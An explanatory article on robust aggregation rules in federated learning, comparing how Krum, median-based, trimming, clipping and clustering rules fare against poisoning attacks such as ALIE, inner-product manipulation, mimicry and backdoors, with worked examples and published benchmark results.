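# Why no single robust aggregation rule is best in federated learning

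## What is a robust aggregation rule, and what would make one the best?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with the devices or organisations that own it. A central server sends the current model to many participants, called clients. Each client uses its own data to compute an update to the model and returns only that update, and the server combines the updates. Google's phone keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. Because the server never sees the clients' data, it has little information for telling an honest update from a faulty or malicious one. A robust aggregation rule combines the updates with a formula meant to keep the model usable even when some of them are bad.

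Researchers have proposed dozens of robust aggregation rules since 2017, and none has performed best in every setting. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) tested eight rules against five kinds of attack and found that the rules kept accuracy fairly high in some cases and failed in others. To explain why, we first need to establish what the server computes, how the rules change that computation, and what "best" could mean.

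### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning under that name, along with the two training algorithms that most work on robustness still uses. Both repeat the same round:

1. The server sends the current model, a long vector of numbers $w$, to $n$ clients.
2. Each client $i$ computes a vector $x_i$ from its own data and sends it back. This is the client update.
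3. The server applies an aggregation rule, which turns $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into a single vector.
4. The server moves the model by that vector and starts the next round.

The two algorithms differ at step 2. In FedSGD, the client computes and sends one gradient, the direction in which its local error rises fastest, and the server takes a step in the opposite direction. In FedAvg, the client takes many gradient steps on its own copy of the model and sends the difference between the final and starting models. Communication is slow compared with local computation, so FedAvg saves time by needing fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Li and colleagues trained for 6,000 rounds with FedSGD but only 600 with FedAvg, using 50 local steps per round. Each FedAvg update combines many local steps, which affects how much honest updates differ.

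In the undefended version of step 3 the server takes the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, sometimes giving more weight to clients with more data. A single client can make that mean equal anything it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with non-zero weights. Suppose client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

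$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i x_i\Big),$$

the honest terms cancel, and the server is left with $U$. Take a model with a single parameter and four honest clients who send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, so that the honest mean is 1.0. A fifth client who wants the server to move by −5 sends −29, and the mean of the five numbers is exactly −5.

The recipe requires knowing everyone else's updates, but an attacker can get close to the same result without that knowledge. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who subtracts the current model from the model they want, then scales up the difference to offset the averaging. With 30 clients of similar size, the scaling factor is about 30. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the averaged model ends up close to the one the attacker wants.

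A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The breakdown point of a rule is the fraction of Byzantine clients at which no guarantee is possible. For the mean it is $1/n$, or one client out of $n$.

### The standard rules

Throughout, $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. Unlike some newer defences, none of the rules below requires the server to hold trusted data.

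An obvious repair is to pick the one update that lies closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed why this fails against two colluding attackers or more: all but one send vectors so remote that they drag the centre of the whole cloud away, and the last attacker sends a vector at that displaced centre and wins. Their rule, Krum, ignores remote vectors when it scores a candidate. Write $N_i$ for the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $x_i$. Krum outputs the update with the smallest score

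$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

Krum favours an update with many close neighbours because it is probably among the honest ones. Krum uses only one client's update, so Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower version that runs Krum $m$ times, removing the winner each time, but left open whether the one-pass version has one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gave a guarantee for a slightly altered one-pass version. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) describe their proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning* as the first for Multi-Krum. It bounds the error in terms of the spread of the honest updates and holds whenever $n>2f$ and $m \le n-f$.

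Papers also define Krum differently. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and Bareilles and colleagues score each update over its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, which relaxes the requirement from $n>2f+2$ to $n>2f$. On the five numbers above, with $f=1$, the 2017 score selects 0.9 and the later one selects 1.0. The difference is harmless here, but results reported for Krum in two papers may come from different functions.

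Two rules work on each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the $n$ values for parameter $k$:

$$g_k=\operatorname{median}(x_{1,k},\dots,x_{n,k}).$$

An attacker's extreme value then counts for no more than any other value on the same side. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the remaining set $U_k$:

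$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x ,$$

which removes the extremes and keeps more of the honest information than a median does.

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_z\sum_{i}\lVert z-x_i\rVert .$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the updates, so a distant update pulls on it no harder than a near one. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) based its method, RFA, on this rule, and many papers call the rule itself RFA. RFA approximates the geometric median through a few rounds of weighted averaging, so it can run on top of cryptographic protocols that hide individual updates from the server. It needs about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

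Clipping rules keep every update and limit its length. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a threshold $M$ and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\max(1,\lVert x_i\rVert/M)} .$$

No client can then contribute more than $M/n$ to the result. Centered clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measures length from a reference point $v$, by default the previous round's aggregate, and computes

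$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-v)\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\Big).$$

The radius $\tau$ limits how far each client can pull the result away from last round's direction. One pass of the formula is usually enough in practice.

Bulyan combines selection with trimming. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server repeatedly applies a base rule such as Krum until it has selected $\theta=n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the $\theta-2f$ values closest to that median. The second stage guards against updates that are close to the honest ones overall but far off in one parameter. But Bulyan requires a stricter limit on attackers, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives as $n\ge 4f+3$.

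Similarity clustering looks only at direction. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates,

$$1-\frac{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert},$$

splits the clients into two groups by that distance, and averages the larger group, on the theory that honest clients point roughly the same way. An attacker can defeat it by sending an enormous vector in an acceptable direction. Li and colleagues therefore proposed ClippedClustering, which first clips every update to the median length of all updates received so far.

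The table applies each rule to the five updates 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −29, where the honest mean is 1.0.

| Rule | What the server must choose | Byzantine clients it allows for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | nothing | none | −5.00 |
| Krum (2017 version) | $f$ | $n>2f+2$ | 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | $f$ and $m$ | $n>2f$ | 1.00 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | under half | 0.90 |
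| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta$ | at most a fraction $\beta$ | 0.87 |
| Geometric median | nothing | under half | 0.90 |
| Norm clipping, $M=2$ | $M$ | no fixed limit; bounds each client's pull | 0.40 |
| Centered clipping, $v=0.8$, $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau$ and a starting point | proof covers up to 10% | 0.84 |
| Bulyan | $f$ and a base rule | $n\ge 4f+3$ | needs 7 clients |
| Similarity clustering | how to form the groups | no guarantee | 1.00 |

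Plain averaging produces exactly the result the attacker wanted. Every robust rule that can run with five clients withstands this crude attack, though norm clipping loses more than half of the honest step. Subtler attacks affect the rules differently because they exploit the assumptions each rule makes.

Some rules depend on the server knowing the number of attackers, $f$. If a second client also sends −29 while the trimmed mean still drops only one value at each end, one −29 stays in the average. Setting $f$ too high is safer but discards more updates from honest clients. The two medians don't require the server to know $f$, which Pillutla and colleagues present as a main advantage of theirs.

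Nearly all the rules also need an honest majority in every round, which an honest majority in the population does not guarantee. If a quarter of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, about 8% of rounds will contain five or more malicious clients. Li and colleagues had all 20 of their clients take part in every round for this reason. Real deployments with millions of phones cannot do that, but drawing hundreds of clients per round makes a malicious majority far less likely.

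The most demanding assumption is that honest updates resemble one another. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues put a number on it. With its terms collected, the condition in their proof is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert,\qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\Big(n+f^2+\frac{f^2(f+2)}{n-2f-2}\Big)},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$. With 20 clients and 5 attackers, $\eta$ comes to about 11.6, so the true gradient has to be more than eleven times as long as the typical honest error. Gradients shrink as training nears a solution, and the guarantee lapses there. The geometric median has a softer version of the same dependence. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the exact geometric median lies within $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times the distance of the farthest honest update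 from any reference point one cares to choose. That factor is 3 when $\theta$ is a quarter and 6 when it is 40%, and a scattered honest crowd makes the bound loose whatever the factor.

In a simple example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of clients, all honest, each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected update is 0, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median always output +1 or −1, however many clients there are.

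### Attackers' goals and means

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker on a stop sign. In an example from Sun and colleagues, it is the green colour of a car, and the attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds. Accuracy on ordinary inputs cannot reveal a backdoor, so tests of backdoor defences also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

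Attackers also differ in what they can alter. Some control only the training data on their devices, while the training software runs as intended. One example is label flipping, where the attacker relabels class $l$ out of $L$ classes as $L-l-1$, so that with the ten digits, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Other attackers control the software and can send any update, including the one that poisoned data would have produced. Backdoor attacks often combine the two methods by training on mislabelled images and then scaling up the resulting update.

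*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, observes that attacks on updates are mostly untargeted, while attacks through data are mostly targeted. It also observes that researchers have usually tested defences against only one of these families. A defence's published success against one is therefore weak evidence that it works against the other. Results also depend on whether the attacker knows the defence. Sun and colleagues assumed an adaptive attacker, who knows the clipping threshold $M$ and always stays just inside it, but many tests use fixed attacks that take no account of the defence.

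### Clients with different data

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as they would if one large dataset were shuffled and divided among the clients. They are non-IID when clients draw from different distributions. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as normal in federated learning, because the data on one person's phone don't represent the data of all users. The proofs for Krum and for Yin and colleagues' two rules assume IID data.

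Experimenters usually create non-IID data with a Dirichlet split. For each class, they draw $n$ random shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, then divide the examples of that class among the clients in those proportions. The shares are nearly equal when $\alpha$ is large, but a few clients get most of a class when $\alpha$ is small. Li and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ with 20 clients, and some clients had no examples of certain classes. An honest client that holds most of the examples of some class may send an update unlike any other, which is hard for a distance-based rule to distinguish from an attack.

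### What "best" could mean

Let $A(r,c)$ be the accuracy of rule $r$ under condition $c$, where a condition is a combination of attack, dataset, training algorithm and data split. Rule $r$ dominates if it does at least as well as every other rule under every condition considered, and better under some. A dominant rule would be the best choice for anyone facing those conditions, whichever attack they expected.

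If no rule dominates, one has to choose how to summarize each rule's accuracy across conditions. Average performance is the mean of $A(r,c)$ over conditions, and it suits someone who can say how often each will occur. Worst-case performance is the minimum of $A(r,c)$, and it suits someone who expects the attacker to pick the most damaging attack available. The software library *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar minimum. It records the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack, then takes the lowest of those values. This can overstate worst-case performance, since a model that peaks early and then collapses is scored at its peak, and the minimum covers only the attacks on the user's list. Regret is the accuracy a rule loses against the best rule for the same condition, $\max_{r'}A(r',c)-A(r,c)$. It does not penalize a rule for conditions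 in which every rule does badly.

Two rows from Li and colleagues show how these can differ. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with IID data, FedAvg, and 5 Byzantine clients out of 20. In both attacks, the Byzantine clients send the honest mean reversed, scaled by 0.5 in the smaller attack and by 100 in the larger. Figures are percentages, and regret is calculated across only these two rules.

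| Rule | Smaller attack | Larger attack | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 73.42 | 61.13 | 67.28 | 61.13 | 11.19 |
| Krum | 54.53 | 72.32 | 63.43 | 54.53 | 18.89 |

The trimmed mean leads on all three summaries but does not dominate, because Krum beats it by 11 points under the larger attack. Its lead on average also depends on weighting the two attacks equally. If more than about 63% of attacks are of the larger kind, Krum has the better average. Plain averaging scored 76.18% under the smaller attack, above both robust rules, but 10.00% under the larger, the same as guessing among ten classes.

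Adding a rule to the comparison changes the regrets, and adding an attack can end one rule's dominance over another. ClippedClustering scored 78.80 and 78.44 in the same two tests, so on this evidence it dominates the trimmed mean, Krum and plain averaging. Under label flipping, with everything else unchanged, it fell to 63.07, while Krum scored 72.22 and the trimmed mean 76.42.

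## Why does a rule that stops one attack let another through?

The server cannot tell whether a client is honest, so it can only check whether the client's update looks unusual, and each standard rule measures this differently. Krum and the geometric median use distance from the other updates. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean use rank, meaning a value's position among all the clients' values for one parameter. Similarity clustering uses the update's direction, and the clipping rules use its size. An attacker gets past a rule by sending a harmful update that looks ordinary on that rule's measure.

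A model with one parameter and ten clients is enough to show the effect. Eight honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, so the honest mean is 1.0. The other two clients are attackers, and both send the same number. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, norm clipping caps each value's magnitude at 2, and similarity clustering averages the values that share the majority's sign.

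| Rule | Measure | Both send −20 | Both send +20 | Both send 0.6 | Both send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | −3.20 | 4.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Krum | distance | 0.90 or 1.10 | 0.90 or 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | rank | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | rank | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Similarity clustering | direction | 1.00 | 4.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
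| Norm clipping | size | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

When the attackers send −20, plain averaging is by far the worst rule. When they send 0.6, it comes second to the median, and Krum comes last. When they send 0.8, no rule in the table beats plain averaging.

The trimmed mean gives 0.90 whether attackers send −20 or 0.6, because it drops the two lowest values either way. This limits the effect of extreme values, but an attacker can get the full effect by sending 0.6, which an honest client also sent. With Krum, attackers at −20 are too far from the honest clients to affect the choice. Attackers at 0.6 are close to the honest client that sent 0.8 and lower its score from 0.38 to 0.21, so Krum now selects it. Similarity clustering recovers the honest mean exactly against −20 but has no defence against +20.

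The median performs well in all four columns, but only two of the ten clients are malicious here and the honest values are nearly symmetric. Six attackers sending −20 would lower it to 0.70.

### Large random or reversed updates

The simplest attacks submit very large updates, such as random noise, and plain averaging has no protection against them. In a model with many parameters, a large noise vector lies far from every honest update and from every other attacker's noise. Krum does not select these vectors because they do not cluster together, and the two medians barely move.

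Clipping works only if the threshold is close to the size of an honest update. Suppose all honest updates have length $\ell$ and point the same way, while $f$ attackers send long vectors in the opposite direction. After clipping at $M>\ell$, the honest direction survives only if

$$(n-f)\,\ell > fM .$$

With 5 attackers among 20 clients, the clipping threshold $M$ has to stay below three times the length of an honest gradient. Gradients shrink during training, so a fixed threshold that was safe at the start can become too high later. In the ten-client example, raising the threshold from 2 to 5 would change the result of norm clipping against the −20 attack from 0.40 to −0.20.

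In a sign-flipping attack, the attacker computes its own gradient and sends the negative, which requires no knowledge of other clients. If $f$ of the $n$ clients do this without scaling the gradient up, plain averaging still moves the model in the right direction, at $(n-2f)/n$ of the normal speed, or half speed with 5 attackers in 20. Distance rules catch the flipped gradient only while the true gradient $g$ is large compared with the noise. If $V$ is the average squared length of the noise in one honest update, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2V$, and between an honest and a flipped one it is about $2V+4\lVert g\rVert^2$. Late in training, $4\lVert g\rVert^2$ is tiny, so the flipped update is hardly an outlier.

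Li and colleagues found that under sign flipping, plain averaging kept 58% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD but fell to chance with FedAvg. In FedAvg the attacker reverses every local step, and accuracy probably fell further because fifty reversed steps produce a much larger update than one.

According to Zhang and colleagues, robust statistics such as Krum and the medians can handle random noise and sign flipping. Yet these crude attacks were among the most damaging on average across the 17 defences in their benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to defences that look for outliers without using a robust statistic.

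### Small shifts inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, took the opposite approach. Their attack, known as ALIE, hides in the natural disagreement among honest clients. For each parameter $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and all of them send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j ,$$

or the same shift with a minus sign. When the data are IID, they can estimate both quantities from their own clients' data without seeing anyone else's update.

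The number $z$ sets how far the attackers go. To control the median, they need a majority on their side of it, including some honest clients even further out than themselves. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two such honest clients complete a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues look for the largest $z$ beyond which a normal distribution would put two of the 50 clients, and get 1.75. Later papers count the two against only the 26 honest clients, which gives about 1.43. For 5 attackers in 25, the two formulas give 0.47 and 0.25, so "ALIE" can mean attacks of quite different strength.

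The trimmed mean fails because the malicious values are not extreme enough for it to remove them all. Krum fails for a reason that is easier to see with distances. If the noise is independent across clients, two honest updates differ by about $2V$ in squared distance, as before. The malicious vector carries no noise of its own, only the shift, so its squared distance from an honest update is about

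$$(1+z^2)\,V .$$

For any $z$ below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Identical copies from other attackers also improve its score. Bulyan has the same problem because its first stage uses Krum. With 51 clients, 12 of them attackers, it selects 27 updates. All 12 malicious updates can be among them, which raises the attackers' share from 24% to 44% before trimming begins.

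Plain averaging did best against this attack in Baruch and colleagues' tests. Averaging dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients move by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by $0.24\times1.5=0.36$. With a shift of one standard deviation and 20% attackers on CIFAR-10, plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45%, Bulyan 52% and Krum 66%. Some of the tests used a larger shift than the attack's own formula gives. For 12 attackers in 51, the formula gives a $z$ of only about 0.6, but the test on handwritten digits used 1.5. The tests also used a variant of the trimmed mean that averages the values nearest the median instead of cutting equal numbers from both ends.

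Attackers can hide a backdoor in the same range by training a model that responds to the trigger, then forcing each parameter back into $\mu_j\pm z\sigma_j$. With $z=0.2$ on handwritten digits, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and on 37% under plain averaging. Plain averaging dilutes the attackers' shift, but this helps only while the shift is small. When Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in training, it worked every time under plain averaging too.

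Other attacks find the limit by optimisation instead of assuming a normal distribution. MinMax, which Zhang and colleagues describe, pushes a malicious update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. In the ten-client example, that limit is exactly 0.6.

### Updates that reverse the aggregate

The guarantees for Krum and the median bound how far the aggregate can lie from the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that this is not enough. The error falls only if the aggregate points within 90 degrees of the true gradient, or in symbols

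$$\langle g,\ \text{aggregate}\rangle \ge 0 .$$

When $g$ is short, a vector can lie close to it and still point the wrong way. In the inner product manipulation (IPM) attack, every attacker sends $-\varepsilon$ times the honest mean. The two attacks compared at the end of the previous section were IPM with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=100$.

For plain averaging the outcome is simple arithmetic. The server gets the honest mean multiplied by

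$$\frac{n-f(1+\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

With 5 attackers in 20, this is 0.625 for $\varepsilon=0.5$, so training only slows down. For $\varepsilon=100$ it is −24.25, so the model moves far in the wrong direction. The sign changes at $\varepsilon=3$.

Krum responds in the opposite way, failing when $\varepsilon$ is small. With 25 clients, 11 of them attackers, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest score. The attackers all send the same update, so each has ten neighbours at distance zero and only its distances to two honest updates add to its score. An honest update's score includes twelve non-zero distances. Krum therefore selects an attacker's update if $\varepsilon$ is small, because those two distances are short, but an honest one if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0,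 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers at −0.1. The honest mean is about 0.22, but Krum selects −0.1.

The median is most vulnerable to large values with the wrong sign. If 12 of 25 clients send values below all the honest ones, the median is the lowest honest value. Xie and colleagues show that the expected lowest value of the 13 honest clients is at least $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29 standard deviations, below the true gradient. For normally distributed noise, the gap is about 1.7 standard deviations. If the true gradient is smaller than the gap, the median has the wrong sign on average. For example, if three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1, but two attackers sending −4 and −2 make the median −0.1.

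These demonstrations use close to the largest number of attackers that the rules allow for. But Li and colleagues found that a single attacker in 20, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, cut the accuracy of Krum and the geometric median by 10%.

In Li and colleagues' tests, similarity clustering collapsed when reversed updates were a hundred times too long, even though a rule that compares directions should exclude reversed updates. They attribute the failure to the updates' size. ClippedClustering avoids that weakness, but Li and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against it. The attacker works out how similar in direction an update must be to join the larger group, picks the most harmful direction that still qualifies, and scales its update to the clipping threshold. With FedSGD and IID data, ClippedClustering withstood this attack when up to 15% of clients were attackers, but training became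 unstable when more than a quarter were.

Attackers can also tune the strength of an attack to the rule they face. González and colleagues built this tuning into ByzFL, which tries a range of values for $z$ or $\varepsilon$ and keeps the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. In their example, the trimmed mean did well against the tuned version of ALIE but did poorly against two other attacks.

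### Copied updates and flipped labels

An attacker can do damage with a genuine update. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the mimic attack, in which all attackers choose one honest client and copy whatever it sends. No filter can separate the copies from the original. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, the chosen client's update is counted six times.

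The attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which the updates vary most, and copy the client furthest along it. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a variant that picks an outlying client with many honest neighbours, which makes the copies harder to detect.

Copying one client's updates does little harm when data are IID, because that client's deviations from the mean are random and largely cancel over many rounds. When clients hold different data, the deviations persist because the copied client's updates favour its own data every round. On handwritten digits, Krum scored 90% under the mimic attack with IID data and 37% when each client held only a few of the digits. Plain averaging scored about 93% in both cases. It gives the copied client too much weight but still uses all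 the others, whereas Krum may use only the copied client.

Label flipping is weaker because the poisoned updates come from ordinary training and are about as large as honest ones. If a quarter of clients flip their labels and the data are IID, three-quarters of the examples in each class still have the right label. With plain averaging, the model learns from noisy labels, so it loses accuracy but remains usable.

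Rank-based rules do well against label flipping. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because flipped labels probably produce values both above and below the honest ones, so they don't pull the median consistently one way. An effective attack on the median has to put all its values on the same side. A rule's success against label flipping is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against IPM.

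ClippedClustering's poor result under label flipping, reported in the previous section, is harder to explain, and Li and colleagues call it surprising. It scored 63%, while clustering without clipping scored 76% in the same test. Shortening an update does not change its direction, so clipping cannot have altered how the server grouped any given set of updates. The difference must come from the lengths of the updates the server averaged and their effect on later training.

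### Small errors that add up

An error of 0.05 or 0.20 in one round matters more when training should be converging than when the honest mean is 1.0. Suppose the model in the ten-client example has reached its optimum, so that every number is lower by 1.0. The honest updates now average zero, and attackers who match the lowest honest client send −0.4. Plain averaging returns −0.08, the median −0.05, the trimmed mean −0.10 and Krum −0.20. With any of these rules, the server moves the model away from its optimum, and the attackers push it the same way again in the next round.

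The drift stops only when the true gradient is strong enough to cancel the push. Suppose the gradient at $w$ is $h(w-w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the optimum and $h$ is the curvature, and each round's aggregate is off by $b$. Then the model settles at a distance $b/h$ from the optimum, with excess error

$$\frac{b^2}{2h}.$$

Further rounds don't reduce the error. Krum's error per round is four times the median's in this example, so its final excess error is sixteen times as large. A flatter error surface, where $h$ is smaller, increases the excess error for every rule.

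Karimireddy and colleagues, in the paper that introduced centered clipping, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the server shuffled the clients' names in each round. For any such method, they construct a training problem on which the expected excess error never falls below a constant times

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{h},$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of attackers and $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians all fall under the theorem. So does centered clipping by itself. It remembers the last aggregate but not which client sent what, and it too lost accuracy against ALIE in their tests.

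Their remedy is client momentum. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i .$$

In a momentum average over rounds, independent noise partly cancels, while a shift that the attackers repeat every round stays at full strength. With $\beta=0.9$, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its original value. An attack that was 1.5 standard deviations from the mean is now 6.5 standard deviations away, where a robust rule can deal with it. The attackers can shrink their shift to fit the narrower spread, but then they do less damage. In tests with five rules and four attacks, momentum generally improved all the rules.

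Momentum exposes attackers only if the same clients stay malicious. If the attackers could be different clients each round, the theorem would apply to every method, even those with memory. Momentum also doesn't reduce lasting differences between clients' data, because those don't average out over time.

Centered clipping uses the previous aggregate as its reference point, which a client that knows the learning rate can estimate from the models the server sends out. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses this estimate to position its updates so that they escape the clipping. The attack also worked against the geometric median and the trimmed mean.

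### Batch size and local steps

Several of these attacks, especially ALIE, rely on differences between honest clients' updates. The size of those differences depends partly on settings unrelated to security.

The noise in a client's gradient depends partly on the batch size, the number of examples used to compute it. The noise's standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so going from 64 examples to 2,500 reduces it about sixfold. When Li and colleagues tested larger batches with FedSGD on CIFAR-10 under the ALIE attack, most rules, including plain averaging, became more robust. But even at 2,500 examples, which was all the data each client had, only ClippedClustering reached an acceptable accuracy. A batch of 2,500 also needs 39 times as much computation per step as a batch of 64.

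Local steps have a similar effect. Over $E$ steps in roughly the same direction, the useful part of an update grows in proportion to $E$, while independent noise grows only with $\sqrt{E}$. The typical cosine similarity between two honest updates is then about

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V/E}.$$

If the squared length of the noise in one gradient is ten times that of the gradient itself, this gives 0.09 for one step and 0.83 for fifty. Li and colleagues measured the same pattern. FedSGD updates pointed in widely different directions, some of them opposite, while FedAvg updates on IID data were almost parallel. Under ALIE on CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 10% with FedSGD and 78% with FedAvg. Extra local steps help less when clients hold different data, because each client moves towards its own optimum.

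An attack's effect also depends on how difficult the task is. Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place. Accuracy fell from 96% to 89% on handwritten digits but from 60% to 28% on CIFAR-10. They explain that clients soon agree on the right direction for an easy task, so an attacker can do less damage.

Taking more local steps can weaken some attacks but strengthen others. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on updates did more damage under FedSGD, where the server aggregates after every step and small deviations accumulate. Most of the data-poisoning attacks they tested, especially backdoors, were stronger with several local steps. Those steps give the attacker time to train the backdoor into its update without hurting accuracy on ordinary inputs.

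## How do the rankings change when the same rules are tested side by side?

A fair ranking requires testing every rule against the same attacks, on the same data, with the same model. Li and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2023, with 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test suite from the same group. FLPoison, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, is the widest, with 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and data split. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests only backdoors.

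| Benchmark | Defences compared | Attacks | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 5 untargeted | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FedSGD, FedAvg |
| Blades | 6 | 6 untargeted | UCI-HAR, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FedSGD, FedAvg |
| FLPoison | 17 | 8 on updates, 7 through data | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FedSGD, FedOpt |
| BackFed | 13 | 5 kinds of backdoor | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST | FedAvg |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST small pictures of clothing, and FEMNIST handwritten characters grouped by writer. UCI-HAR contains motion readings from the phones of 30 volunteers. FedOpt is a variant of FedAvg with an adjustable server step size. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1, so their FedOpt results are comparable with FedAvg results elsewhere.

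### One attack swapped for another

The table gives Li and colleagues' accuracies on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, rounded to whole percentages. Chance is 10%.

| Rule | No attack | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82 | 81 | 10 | 58 | 76 | 10 | 10 |
| Krum | 67 | 58 | 51 | 65 | 68 | 10 | 60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 79 | 44 | 33 | 69 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
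| Trimmed mean | 82 | 51 | 35 | 68 | 55 | 10 | 16 |
| Geometric median | 63 | 59 | 37 | 65 | 67 | 26 | 23 |
| Centered clipping | 82 | 81 | 9 | 16 | 23 | 39 | 10 |
| Similarity clustering | 82 | 80 | 10 | 62 | 76 | 77 | 10 |
| ClippedClustering | 82 | 80 | 81 | 78 | 79 | 10 | 74 |

ClippedClustering ranks first, or within about a point of first, in every column except ALIE, where it drops to chance while similarity clustering scores 77%. The two rules differ only in clipping, which raises accuracy by 71 points under the large IPM attack and lowers it by 67 under ALIE.

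The best rule also depends on how the results are summarised. ClippedClustering has the highest average accuracy over the six attacks, at 67%, followed by similarity clustering at 53% and Krum at 52%. The geometric median averages only 46%, but it has the best worst-case accuracy, at 23%, and the smallest maximum regret, at 51 points. Because 23% is still too low for a model to be deployed, none of the rules would be usable if the attacker were expected to choose the most damaging of the six attacks.

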